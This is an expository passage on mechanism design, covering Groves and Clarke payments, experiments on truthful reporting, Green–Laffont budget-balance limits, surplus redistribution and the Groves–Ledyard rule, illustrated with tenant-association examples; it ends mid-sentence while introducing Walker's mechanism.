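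Suppose there are only two outcomes, acceptance and rejection, and Ben and Chloe's reports sum to −40. With those reports fixed, Ana's payment can depend only on the decision, because if two reports led to the same decision at different prices, she would always submit the cheaper one. Let $p$ be the extra amount she pays if the deal is accepted rather than rejected. She wants acceptance if it is worth more than $p$ to her, but it is efficient only if it is worth more than 40 to her. If $p$ were 45 and the deal were worth 42 to her, she would understate its value to stop it. If $p$ were 35 and the deal were worth 38, she would overstate its value to get it. So $p$ must be 40, as in the Groves formula. The delegate can still choose $h_i$, the amount Ana pays on rejection.

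This argument works only if Ana's possible values include some just below 40 and some just above it. If the delegate knew that the deal was worth either 0 or 100 to Ana, any price difference between 0 and 100 would keep her honest, and schemes outside the Groves family would work too. This is the reason for the condition that the domain be rich enough.

Under these theorems, a designer who dislikes the payments can only adjust $h_i$ or give up either efficiency or strategyproofness. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) adjust $h_i$ in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*. They want to share an auction's profit with the bidders while keeping the auction efficient and strategyproof, so Holmström's theorem limits them to Groves schemes. They also require that no bidder prefer another bidder's outcome to her own. Under these conditions, they find alternatives to Clarke's version only when the seller has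 to produce the goods and there are at least three different marginal costs.

### Whether people are honest in the laboratory

The proof shows that honesty is a best choice, but not that people will recognise it as one. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the pivotal rule. They assigned each subject a positive or negative value for a project, explained the rule to groups of five or ten, and asked subjects to report their values. Each subject knew only her own value. According to Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, about one report in ten was honest, and 13 of 20 subjects never reported their true value. This failure was worse than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected from earlier research, and they did not settle its cause. They also doubted that the mechanism deserved further practical consideration.

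Mori and Kawagoe (2001) proposed an explanation. Honesty is the only report that is best whatever the others do, but in any particular situation some other report does equally well, just as Ana can say 41 or 5,000 instead of 50. A subject who exaggerates and suffers no harm learns nothing from it. Mori and Kawagoe varied how much subjects could find out about their payoffs. Some had only the rules, some experienced a variety of true values, and some received detailed payoff tables. Experience with different values made the misreports smaller. Payoff tables raised the rate of honesty from 16% to 47%, according to Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*.

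Individually harmless misreports can together produce a bad decision. Suppose Ben and Chloe each report −60 in Example A while Ana honestly reports 50, so the delegate rejects the deal. Neither Ben nor Chloe is pivotal, because the other's report is enough to reject the deal, so neither pays anything. Ana could reverse the decision only by paying 120. These reports therefore form a Nash equilibrium with an inefficient result, and Ben and Chloe could also agree to make them. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many strategyproof mechanisms have such unwanted equilibria.

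Example B has no dishonest equilibrium if members report only their ideal rates. Any change in a member's report moves the rate, so honesty is her only best reply to any fixed reports from the others. In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom (2003) tested whether this difference matters. They compared the pivotal rule, a strategyproof mechanism with many Nash equilibria, with a strategyproof Groves scheme that has only one. The Groves scheme was for single-peaked preferences, and pairs of subjects used it to choose the level of a public good. Healy reports that both members of a pair played the dominant strategy in about half the cases under the pivotal rule and in 81% under the Groves scheme. This suggests that a delegate is more likely to get honest answers when it asks for an exchange rate than when it asks for the value of a single deal.

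Healy's own experiment resembles Example B with weights. Twenty students at the California Institute of Technology played a VCG mechanism in groups of five for 50 rounds. After subtracting each student's equal share of the cost, the five ideal levels of the public good were 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, with weights of 1, 8, 2, 6 and 4. The efficient level was the weighted mean, about 4.8. Each student reported two numbers, equivalent to an ideal level and a weight. The students knew only their own preferences, but they could use a calculator to see the effect of hypothetical reports.

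When members report two numbers, an ideal and a weight, honesty is no longer the only best reply. In Example B, the member with ideal 8 and weight 1 could claim an ideal of 4 and a weight of 5. The rate would still be 3 and she would still pay 6.25. Other combinations would give the same result, and they all lie on a curve through her true values. In Healy's version, the equivalent reports form a straight line.

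Fifty-four per cent of the students' reports were fully honest, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds. Most of the rest lay close to the student's line of best replies, which Healy calculated by assuming that she expected the others to repeat their average reports from the previous five rounds. Half of the dishonest reports were within 1.3 degrees of the line, as an angle measured from the honest report, and 81% were within 10 degrees. The sample was too small for a formal test. The pattern remained when Healy left out reports with one true number, which lie close to most of the lines anyway.

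Many students therefore seem to have looked for the report that gave them the best outcome, true or not. The decisions were still good, and the VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the five that Healy compared. That ranking depends partly on the preferences used, under which honest reports would have left very little surplus.

Homma and colleagues tested a case closer to Example A. Two subjects decided whether to carry out a project that cost 20, and they would split the cost equally. The project was worth 9 to one of them and 13 to the other, so their net values were −1 and +3. The subjects saw payoff tables but no explanation of the rule, and they played 20 rounds with changing partners. Both members of a pair chose a best report in 61% of cases when they could see each other's payoffs, and in 74% when they could see only their own.

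These rates look far better than those of Attiyeh and colleagues, but they overstate how often subjects reported their exact values. Because reports were whole numbers, a report one below the true value was just as good for the person who made it. Both members gave their exact values in 26 of 400 cases with full information and in 56 of 400 without it. Reporting one below the true value could still hurt the partner. When the first subject reported 8 instead of 9, her own payoff stayed the same, but the second subject's pivotal payment rose from 1 to 2.

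The decisions were usually right despite this. When subjects knew only their own payoffs, at least 371 of the 400 pairs went ahead with the project. Homma and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme in which both members offer money and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. Only 103 of 400 pairs succeeded under it. When subjects could see each other's payoffs, 316 pairs succeeded with voluntary offers, and they ended up better off than under the pivotal rule because no money was wasted. The pivotal rule also left the first subject worse off than if there had been no project, since she paid 10 for something worth 9. Ben and Chloe have the same complaint in Example A.

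A delegate that needs a single yes-or-no decision can tolerate slightly inaccurate reports. It has less reason to trust the numbers if it wants to reuse them, for instance when the landlord changes the offer. The better results also come from pairs with complete payoff tables, and a large association would struggle to give its members anything as clear.

### What the payments take for granted

The proof adds a member's value for the decision to the money she receives, so it depends on quasi-linear utility. Suppose the most Ana would pay for acceptance falls from 50 to 35 if she first has to pay a large fixed charge. In a Groves scheme, that charge may be part of $h_i$, which depends on the others' reports. She then cannot work out her honest answer until she knows their reports, so the scheme no longer guarantees that she can ignore them.

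Members must also be able to pay. If Ana has only 25, the delegate cannot charge her 40 for a deal that is worth 50 to her. It could reject the deal, which would be inefficient, or cap her payment at 25. But a capped payment would no longer match the 40 that the others lose, so Ana would gain 5 by claiming 50 even if the deal were worth only 30 to her.

Any unit can replace money if members can transfer it and all value it equally. Hours of work for the association would qualify only if an hour were equally burdensome to every tenant. Money itself does not meet this condition in an association of rich and poor tenants.

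The scheme also assumes *private values*: each member can judge what a decision is worth to her without knowing what the others know. This assumption fails if Ben has learned that the landlord's repair firm is about to close, because his information also affects what the package is worth to Ana. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that when values depend on other members' information, no payments can generally secure the efficient decision.

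Pram and Schipper study a related problem, in which some members have not thought of a possibility that matters. Their example is a construction site near a railway station, where digging may uncover an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. A delegate that has not thought of the bomb and collects reports only once cannot ask about it, and the member who has thought of it may prefer to keep quiet.

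In Pram and Schipper's mechanism, the delegate tells everyone which possibilities members have raised in their reports, lets them revise their values, and repeats this until nobody wants to add anything. The payments follow the Groves formula, with an extra reward for a member who is the only one to raise everything that turns out to matter. The other members pay for this reward, so it does not affect the overall budget. But a member who willingly joined may regret it once she has to pay for a possibility that someone else thought of first.

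## The surplus that honest reporting leaves, and how much can be returned

Under Clarke's rule, Ana pays 40 for a deal that makes the group only 10 better off. If the delegate destroys the money, the three tenants end up with a combined loss of 30. They would have done better with a majority vote, which rejects the package and leaves everyone at 0.

The delegate cannot simply hand the money back, because members who expected a share would exaggerate to enlarge it.

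### The Green–Laffont impossibility

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no mechanism is efficient, strategyproof and exactly balanced when members may hold any values. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) gives the example of friends choosing a film together. To use Clarke's rule, they would have to find a third party willing to take their payments.

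Because an efficient and strategyproof mechanism must be a Groves scheme, the designer can adjust only $h_i$. Let $V(r)$ be the highest total value that any decision achieves according to the reports. Adding up the Groves payments gives

$$\sum_i t_i = \sum_i h_i(r_{-i}) - (n-1)\,V(r)$$

The payments therefore sum to zero for all reports exactly when

$$V(r) = \sum_i g_i(r_{-i})$$

for some functions $g_i$, with $h_i = (n-1)g_i$. In words, the maximal total value must split into terms that each omit some member. Pram and Schipper credit this condition to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977.

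Example A fails the condition. Its $V$ is the sum of the three values if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose Ana's value could be 50 or 35, Ben's −30 or 0, and Chloe's −10 or 0. The table gives $V$ in all eight cases, with a sign for each row.

| Sign | Ben's and Chloe's values | $V$ if Ana's value is 50 | $V$ if Ana's value is 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | −30 and −10 | 10 | 0 |
| − | −30 and 0 | 20 | 5 |
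| − | 0 and −10 | 40 | 25 |
| + | 0 and 0 | 50 | 35 |
| | Signed total | 0 | 5 |

If $V$ were a sum of terms that each omit someone's report, the two signed totals would be equal. A term that omits Ben's report has the same value whether he reports −30 or 0, and those rows have opposite signs, so it cancels within each column. A term that omits Chloe's report cancels in the same way, and a term that omits Ana's report is the same in both columns. But the totals are 0 and 5, so no choice of $h_i$ can balance the payments in all eight cases.

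The difficulty arises where the group switches from rejecting to accepting, because that switch depends on all three values at once. If the deal were so good that no possible report could stop it, $V$ would be the sum of the three values, which splits easily, but the delegate would have no decision to make.

### Example B balances until intensity is private

Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb showed in 1975 that exact balance is possible when losses are quadratic, as in Example B. The maximal total value there is minus the smallest total loss, and that loss can be written as a sum over pairs of members:

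$$\sum_i (a_i - m)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2$$

Each term on the right involves only two members, so in any group of three or more it omits somebody.

Clarke's rule collects the total loss divided by $n-1$, which is $34/4 = 8.5$. This equals the sum of $(a_i-a_j)^2/20$ over all pairs of members. The delegate can return the money by dividing each pair's term equally among the three members outside the pair. For example, the term for the members with ideals 3 and 8 is $25/20 = 1.25$, so each of the other three receives about 0.42. No member can change her own rebate, because she shares only in terms for pairs that exclude her.

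| Member's ideal rate | Clarke payment | Rebate | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.93 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.93 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.18 | −1.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.27 | −2.27 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 0.18 | 6.07 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The rebates are rounded. The group gets honest reports and the efficient rate of 3, and no money leaves the group. In effect, the member with ideal 8 pays the others for moving the rate towards her ideal. The method fails with only two members because there is no one outside the pair.

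It also fails once members report how much they care. If member $i$'s loss is $w_i$ times the squared distance, the smallest total loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j (a_i - a_j)^2}{\sum_k w_k}$$

When the delegate already knows the weights, the denominator is a fixed number and each term still involves only two members' reports. If the weights are private, the denominator contains everyone's report.

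Differentiating the expression once with respect to each of the five weights confirms that no rearrangement helps. A sum of terms that each omit some member would give zero, because every term is constant in at least one weight. In Example B, with all weights equal to 1, the result is $-6 \times 34/625$, or about −0.33, where 34 is the total loss at the efficient rate. The result would therefore be zero only if all the members agreed.

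Private information about intensity therefore prevents the budget from balancing here. A group that lets members report only their ideal rates can return all the money it collects. If it also wants to give more weight to members who care more, it must accept a surplus, a worse decision or a weaker guarantee of honesty.

### Returning part of the surplus

When the delegate can't balance the budget exactly, it can still return some of the money, as long as each member's rebate does not depend on her own report. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 proposed rules of this kind. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) describes Cavallo's version. For each member, the delegate holds the others' reports fixed and works out the smallest total it could have collected across all the reports she might have made. It pays her $1/n$ of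 that amount. The rebates can't exceed what the delegate collected, so it never runs a deficit.

In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) applies the rule to an auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, where the winner pays 6. Each bidder receives a third of the smallest revenue possible given the other two bids, which is the lower of those two bids. The rebates are therefore 1/3, 1/3 and 2, which return a total of 8/3 out of the 6 paid. In Example B, the same calculation returns 6.375 out of 8.5.

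It returns nothing in Example A. Whatever Ana and Chloe report, Ben might have strongly supported the deal. If he had valued it at +20, the delegate would have accepted without Ana's support, and she would have paid nothing. The smallest total consistent with the others' reports is therefore zero for Ben, and the same is true for Ana and Chloe.

Prior knowledge about the members would help a little. If the delegate knew that Ben and Chloe could only lose from acceptance, the smallest totals would be 10 for Ben and 20 for Chloe, and their rebates would be 3.33 and 6.67. The delegate would still keep 30, and the group would be 20 worse off than under rejection.

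Returning the surplus has proved much easier in auctions than in joint decisions. In 2009, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, and separately Hervé Moulin, found the rules with the best worst-case performance for auctions of several identical items. Each bidder's rebate is a weighted sum of the other bids, with weights that depend on how the bids rank. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Guo and Conitzer had a language model write mechanisms as short programs, and it rediscovered an existing redistribution rule.

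For joint decisions, researchers have concentrated on the *public project problem*, in which a group decides whether to build something that all its members can use, and each member keeps an equal share of the cost if it is not built. Example A fits if the project costs 90 and is worth 80 to Ana, nothing to Ben and 20 to Chloe. Each pays 30 if it goes ahead, so their net values are again +50, −30 and −10.

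The usual measure of success is the share of ideal welfare that members are sure to keep, whatever their values. Ideal welfare is the total value of the project or its cost, whichever is higher, because members keep that money if they don't build. In the example, ideal welfare is 100, and Clarke's rule leaves members with 60.

The best possible guarantee for three members is two-thirds, and researchers know the best rules only for groups of up to five. For larger groups of $n$ members with arbitrary values, the best proven guarantee was $(n+1)/(2n)$, which Guo published in 2019 and which falls towards one half as the group grows. Guo also had a mechanism whose guarantee approached 1, but only if all values were fractions with a limited denominator. Without that assumption, the mechanism can take almost three times the ideal welfare from the members, as it does when each values the project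 at exactly $1/n$ of its cost.

Guo's new mechanism removes the assumption. Its guaranteed share is $1 - O(1/\log\log n)$, meaning that the shortfall from 1 is at most a constant times $1/\log\log n$ in large groups. It works in stages:

1. The delegate could return all the money if each member's $h_i$ could depend on the *shortfall*, the amount by which the total reported value falls below the cost. But the shortfall depends partly on her own report.
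2. The delegate therefore estimates it from the other reports. It fills in her missing report with each of the others in turn and averages the results.
3. It estimates the error of this estimate in the same way and adds a correction. Then it estimates the error that remains, and so on for $m$ rounds.
4. Finally, it adds a small charge, again based only on the others' reports, to cover the largest deficit that the remaining error could cause.

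Guo proves that the mechanism keeps at least

$$1 - 2\left(\frac{1}{H_m} + \frac{4m2^m}{n}\right), \qquad H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$$

of ideal welfare. More rounds reduce the first fraction very slowly and increase the second very quickly. Whatever the number of rounds, the bound is below zero for groups of fewer than about 10,300 members. It overtakes the earlier guarantee of one half only with more than 100 trillion members. The mechanism may perform better than its bound, and Guo says that some of his estimates are crude, but for a real association the result is a statement about what is possible in principle. He discloses that an AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the construction and a first proof that people could not read. He then rewrote the argument and checked every line.

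Even a good guarantee of this type may leave members worse off. Guo does not require that anyone gain from taking part, and when nothing is built, the measure counts the project's cost as welfare because members keep that money. In the example, two-thirds of ideal welfare is about 67, but the tenants would have a total of 90 if they had never considered the project. Only a guarantee above 90% would rule out a collective loss for them.

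### Ignoring one member

The group can also balance the budget exactly by accepting a worse decision. Green and Laffont proposed that the delegate choose one member at random, ignore her report, apply Clarke's rule to the rest, and give her whatever they pay. Her report affects neither the decision nor the amount she receives, so she has no reason to lie. The others have no reason to lie either, because they face Clarke's rule.

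| Ignored member | Decision | Payment | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reject | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Accept | Ana pays Ben 10 | 40 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| Chloe | Accept | Ana pays Chloe 30 | 20 | −30 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | | | 20 | −16.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The delegate makes the wrong choice only when it ignores Ana, and the tenants keep two-thirds of the possible gain on average. Clarke's rule with the money destroyed, by contrast, costs them 30.

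The method also works when members report weights. In Example B with equal weights, the expected loss is 36.1, compared with 34 at the efficient rate and 39 at the median. If the member with ideal 8 cares ten times as much as the others, the expected loss is about 171, compared with 114 at the efficient rate and 363 at the median. Nearly all of the extra loss comes from the one draw in five in which she is ignored and the rate drops to 1.75. So a group whose members differ greatly in intensity runs a small risk of a very bad decision.

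Nath and Sandholm prove that some form of this drawback is unavoidable for rules that do not use chance and are strategyproof, exactly balanced and *neutral*, meaning that the names of the outcomes do not matter. Any such rule must completely ignore at least one member's report. Nath and Sandholm call this member a *sink* because the others' money flows to her.

They then calculate the worst possible loss when each member's value for each outcome lies within a range of width $M$. In a group of $n$ members, the best deterministic rule can fall short of the efficient total by as much as $M$, which is $1/n$ of $nM$. Choosing the sink at random reduces this fraction to about $1/(2n)$ when there are two outcomes, but doesn't improve the worst case when there are more outcomes than members.

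These fractions shrink as the group grows, but the total loss does not approach zero. If acceptance could be worth anything from −100 to 100 to each tenant, a group of any size could lose up to 100 with a fixed sink. With a random sink, the largest expected loss would be about 67 for three members and close to 50 for a large group. Large groups benefit because they spread the loss over more people.

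Nath and Sandholm also tested the random sink on film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester, in groups of 10 to 210. The average loss was roughly a fifth of the worst-case figure in the smallest groups and almost a hundredth of it in the largest. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because ratings on a fixed scale cannot show that one person cares fifty times as much as another, which is when ignoring somebody does the most damage. Many ratings were also missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random draws from other people's ratings of the same item.

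Allocating a single object is an easier problem than the tenants' because each person cares only about whether she gets it herself, and more elaborate lotteries can do much better there. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2016) uses the example of heirs deciding which of them gets an item from an estate. Under the Green–Laffont method, the heir who values it most receives it with probability $1 - 1/n$, or about 93% with 14 heirs. The paper considers rules in which an heir's chance depends only on where her bid ranks. For up to eight heirs, it finds no such rule that beats the Green–Laffont method. With 14, its best rule gives the item to the heir who values it most 99.4% of the time, and it remains strategyproof and exactly balanced.

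A delegate with good statistics about its members could instead use a computer to search for the best balanced rule. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, explains that this is easy for a small, fixed number of members if the rule may use lotteries, because the search is then a linear program. He notes that many real groups would not accept a lottery. Nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find the best balanced rule without one.

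Nath and Sandholm show that even if a deterministic rule may both lose some money and make some bad decisions, the combined loss per member cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/n$. In 2018, Moritz Drexl and Andreas Kleiner looked for the best deterministic, strategyproof rule for yes-or-no decisions that treats all members alike, counting money that leaves the group as a loss. Under common assumptions about how values are distributed, that rule is a vote with a suitable majority threshold and no payments. So a group that has to destroy its surplus may do better to ignore how strongly its members feel.

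### Uncertainty about the payment rule

Odahara keeps both the efficient decision and exact balance by leaving members uncertain about who will receive the surplus. Before anyone reports, the delegate publishes two payment rules and a procedure for choosing between them. The choice must depend on some outside event that no one in the group can influence or predict. In Example A, the two rules could be:

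- Rule 1: each member pays her Clarke payment, but Ben and Chloe each receive half of the total collected.
- Rule 2: each member pays her Clarke payment, but Ana receives the whole total.

| | Clarke's rule | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ben pays | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Chloe pays | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 0 | 0 |

No money leaves the group under either rule. Odahara assumes each member judges the arrangement by the rule that is worse for her. Ana therefore expects to pay 40, while Ben and Chloe expect to pay nothing. These are the Clarke payments, and the expected payments match Clarke's for any reports the members might make, so honesty is as good a choice as it was under Clarke's rule. Two payment rules are enough for a group of any size.

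The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about worst-case reasoning. If Ben thinks there is any chance of Rule 1, he can gain by claiming a loss of 39, because Ana would then pay 49 and his share would rise from 20 to 24.5. With even odds, he gains 2.25 on average. Under Odahara's assumption he gives this possibility no weight, but even then he is indifferent between claiming 30 and claiming 39. If Chloe reasons the same way and claims a loss of 19, she and Ben together stop an efficient deal.

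The delegate also can't tell members the probability of each rule. Suppose everyone knows it and cares about her average payment. The payments sum to zero under both rules, so the average payments also sum to zero, but they would have to sum to 40 to match Clarke's rule.

Partial information about the odds creates a different problem. Suppose the delegate uses three rules and guarantees that each has a probability of at least 4/15. A tenant who fears the worst then gives a weight of 0.8 to the plain average of her three possible payments and 0.2 to the highest of them. When the delegate adds these amounts across all the tenants, the plain averages cancel, so 0.2 times the sum of the highest payments must equal 40. That sum is therefore 200, and at least one of the three tenants must face a possible bill of 66.7 or more, which is more than the deal is worth to any of them.

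Odahara accepts that the method suits one-off settlements or those made under changing conditions, since members who use it regularly can learn the odds. He can adjust the rules for members who give some weight to the best case, but only if he knows how much weight they give it and the weight on the worst case exceeds $1/n$. If the group may leave some money with an outsider, he considers Bailey–Cavallo-type rebates more robust.

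### Giving the surplus to outsiders

Money paid to someone outside the group still benefits the recipient, unlike money that the delegate destroys, and Conitzer treats the two cases separately. If a charity receives Ana's 40, the tenants lose 30 between them and the charity gains 40, for a total gain of 10, the full value of the deal. But the tenants bear the cost, so before they know who will want what, they may all prefer a rule that keeps the money among themselves.

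The choice of recipient can also spoil the incentives. If Ben values each unit that the charity receives at a tenth of a unit for himself, he gains 0.9 by claiming a loss of 39, because Ana then pays 9 more to the charity. The gift works like a small rebate to him. The group therefore needs a recipient whose income its members do not care about.

The recipient of the surplus must not influence the decision either. The landlord would be a particularly bad choice because he could profit by offering packages that divide the tenants. A company that runs the delegate and keeps the surplus would also earn more when members disagree, and would have a motive to misstate the reports. Odahara points out that an operator whose account always ends at zero has no direct financial stake in the result.

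Two groups with separate decisions can avoid these problems by exchanging their surpluses. Each member's rebate then comes from reports made in the other group, which she cannot affect. The exchange satisfies Holmström's condition because the total value for both groups is the sum of two terms, each of which omits everyone in the other group. The exchange works only if no one belongs to both groups or cares about the other group's decision.

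The exchange can still be very uneven. If the tenants of Example A swapped surpluses with the five members of Example B, they would hand over 40 and receive 8.5, which would leave them 21.5 worse off than if they had rejected the deal. Groups of similar size that face similar decisions every year could expect these differences to even out over time, but they could not count on that in any particular year.

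## Balancing the budget with a weaker guarantee: Groves–Ledyard and expected-externality payments

Rebates, ignored members and swapped surpluses are all meant to keep honesty a best choice whatever the others report. In the late 1970s, economists showed that a group can have an efficient decision and exact balance in every case if it accepts a weaker guarantee. In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (1977), Groves and Ledyard proposed payments that lead to an efficient Nash equilibrium. In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published payment rules that make honesty best on average.

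### The Groves–Ledyard rule

The Groves–Ledyard rule is for *public goods*, which all members enjoy whoever pays for them. For the tenants, this could be a caretaker's time, at a cost of $q$ per hour. Each member names an increment $x_i$, the number of hours she wants to add to what the others have requested. She can name a negative number to subtract hours. The delegate buys the total, $y = \sum_i x_i$, and charges her

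$$t_i = \frac{q\,y}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_{-i})^2 - \sigma^2_{-i}\right]$$

The first term is an equal share of the cost. The squared term is a penalty for naming a number far from the others' mean, $\bar{x}_{-i}$, and the group chooses the penalty rate $\gamma$ in advance. The last term gives her back an amount that depends on how widely the others' messages are spread:

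$$\sigma^2_{-i} = \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \ne i}} (x_j - x_k)^2$$

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, credit this rule as the first suggestion of quadratic pricing for collective decisions.

The payments add up to exactly $qy$, whatever messages the members send. The penalties, before multiplying by $\gamma/2$, sum to $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j<k}(x_j-x_k)^2$. Each pair of messages also appears in the refunds of the $n-2$ members outside the pair, so the refunds have the same total, and the penalties and refunds cancel. This method, which needs at least three members, also balanced Example B, where members received rebates only from pairs that excluded them.

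To see why an equilibrium is efficient, suppose member $i$ raises her message slightly. The total rises by the same amount, and her refund doesn't change because it depends only on the others. Her payment rises at the rate $q/n + \gamma(x_i - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the messages. She has no reason to move when this equals her marginal value:

$$v_i'(y) = \frac{q}{n} + \gamma\,(x_i - \bar{x})$$

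Adding these conditions over all members gives $\sum_i v_i'(y) = q$, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The last hour is then worth as much to the group as it costs. If each further hour is worth less to the members than the one before, $y$ is the efficient number of hours.

The penalty makes agreement possible. Any member can set the total to any level by adjusting her own message, so the group can settle only where everyone wants the same total. With $\gamma = 0$, all members would pay the same price per hour and would almost always want different totals. With a positive $\gamma$, those who ask for more than average face a higher price for one more hour, and those who ask for less face a lower one.

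Unlike Clarke's rule, the Groves–Ledyard rule doesn't depend on quasi-linear utility. If a member's wealth affects what an hour is worth to her, the same argument works using the amount she would pay for one more hour at her current wealth. The equilibrium is then efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

### Balancing Example B when intensity is private

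The rule carries over to Example B if the exchange rate takes the place of the caretaker's hours. Setting a rate costs nothing, so $q = 0$, and the rate $r$ is the sum of the messages. Suppose the member with ideal 8 cares ten times as much as the others. A member with ideal $a_i$ and weight $w_i$ then sends the equilibrium message

$$x_i = \frac{r}{n} + \frac{2w_i\,(a_i - r)}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the result is as follows.

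| Member's ideal rate | Weight | Message | Loss at rate 6.2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 27.2 | −17.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 27.2 | −17.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 17.8 | −20.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 10.3 | −23.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 4.81 | 31.9 | 79.5 |
| Total | | 6.21 | 114.4 | 0 |

The group gets the efficient rate and loses no money, even though the delegate does not know the weights in advance. No strategyproof mechanism can do this for all possible weights.

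In exchange, members no longer report what they want. The last member's message of 4.81 is neither her ideal rate nor her weight, and it is her best message only because the others' messages sum to 1.4. If they summed to 3, her best message would be 3.79. Groves and Ledyard explain that a message in effect describes a member's values by a quadratic curve whose curvature the rule fixes for everyone. A member can't send her true values, so she has to choose the curve that best approximates them near the final outcome.

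When $\gamma = 10$, the fixed curve happens to have the right shape for the four ordinary members, so each does best to name a fifth of her ideal rate, whatever the others do. If the fifth member also had an ordinary weight, this would be true of everyone, and the payments would match those of Clarke's rule with rebates. But the fifth member has weight 10, and her values curve much more sharply, so her best report depends on what the others report.

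Groves and Ledyard's claim that members reveal their true preferences under the rule holds only in a narrow sense. At equilibrium, the delegate can work out from the messages how much each member would pay for a slightly higher rate, but it learns nothing about her values at other rates. It therefore cannot reuse the messages if the landlord changes the offer.

A delegate might instead ask for ideals and weights and compute the equilibrium messages itself. That would bring back the incentive to lie, because the resulting mechanism would be efficient and balanced and so, by Green and Laffont's theorem, could not be strategyproof. In the example, one of the members with ideal 1 could claim an ideal of 1.64. The delegate would then lower the last member's message, and the misreporting member's loss minus the money she receives would fall from 9.50 to 9.41.

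The gain is small here, but Groves and Ledyard acknowledge the general problem that a sophisticated member can benefit if she foresees how the others will react to her. Their result assumes that she takes the others' messages as given, as a shopper does with prices.

### What the size of the penalty changes

The rate $\gamma$ at which the rule penalises disagreement does not affect the efficient decision, but it greatly affects how much members pay. A higher $\gamma$ leads to smaller payments in equilibrium because members bring their messages closer together. If $\gamma$ rises from 10 to 100 in the example, every payment falls to a tenth. The last member still gets a rate of 6.2, but she pays about 8 instead of 79.5.

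If her four neighbours had chosen a rate without her, they would have picked 1.75 and lost 2.75 between them. At a rate of 6.2 they lose 82.5. With $\gamma = 10$ they receive 79.5, which leaves them about as well off as without her. With $\gamma = 100$ they receive only about 8, which leaves them about 72 worse off. None of the four can do better by lowering their own message alone, because it would then be too far from the mean.

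Members may therefore do worse by taking part than by staying out. Groves and Ledyard describe an extreme case in which everyone but one person has the same preferences. That person receives no refund because the others' messages don't differ, while everyone else receives one. If the majority wants to spend nearly all its income on the public good, it may unintentionally bankrupt her.

Such cases can also leave the rule with no equilibrium. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, took up the question of existence to show that their efficiency theorem was not empty. With quasi-linear utility and values that curve downwards, there is at most one equilibrium, because there is only one efficient total and the condition above then determines every message. Without quasi-linear utility, there may be several equilibria, and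 members would have to settle on the same one.

### Getting to the equilibrium

Even a unique equilibrium is of little use if members cannot find it. To choose a message, each member needs to know only the mean and spread of the others' messages, not their preferences or individual messages. But the messages all depend on one another, so the natural approach is for members to send them repeatedly and adjust.

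Suppose the members of Example B have equal weights, and each replies to the messages of the previous round. If the rate was off by some amount in one round, the error in the next is that amount multiplied by

$$\frac{0.8\gamma - 8}{0.8\gamma + 2}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the factor is about −2.6. If the rate is 1 too high, all five members lower their messages to correct it, and the rate ends up 2.6 too low. Each later correction overshoots by more, so the process never settles. With $\gamma = 10$, the group reaches the efficient rate in one round. With $\gamma = 100$, the error shrinks by only 12% per round, because members want to stay near the mean and so hardly move it.

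A rate that works for a small group can fail in a large one. With 50 members and $\gamma = 10$, the factor would be about −7.5. Muench and Walker raised a related doubt in *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983). They accepted that an efficient equilibrium exists but gave an example suggesting that an economy with many people may have trouble reaching it.

Groves and Ledyard described their work as a static analysis, named an explicit adjustment process as the next step, and did not claim that their rule was ready for use.

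### Hurwicz's and Walker's designs

Leonid Hurwicz in 1979 and Mark Walker in 1981 published mechanisms that are also efficient and balanced in equilibrium, but leave no one worse off than if the group had bought nothing. They are designed to reach a *Lindahl allocation*, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Each member has her own price per unit, which equals her marginal value at the chosen amount, and the prices add up to the unit cost. A delegate cannot reach this outcome by asking members for their marginal values and charging accordingly, because members would understate their values. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) note that Groves–Ledyard equilibria are efficient but are not Lindahl allocations.

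Walker's mechanism arranges the members in a circle. Each names an increment as before, and the delegate buys the total. A member's price per unit is

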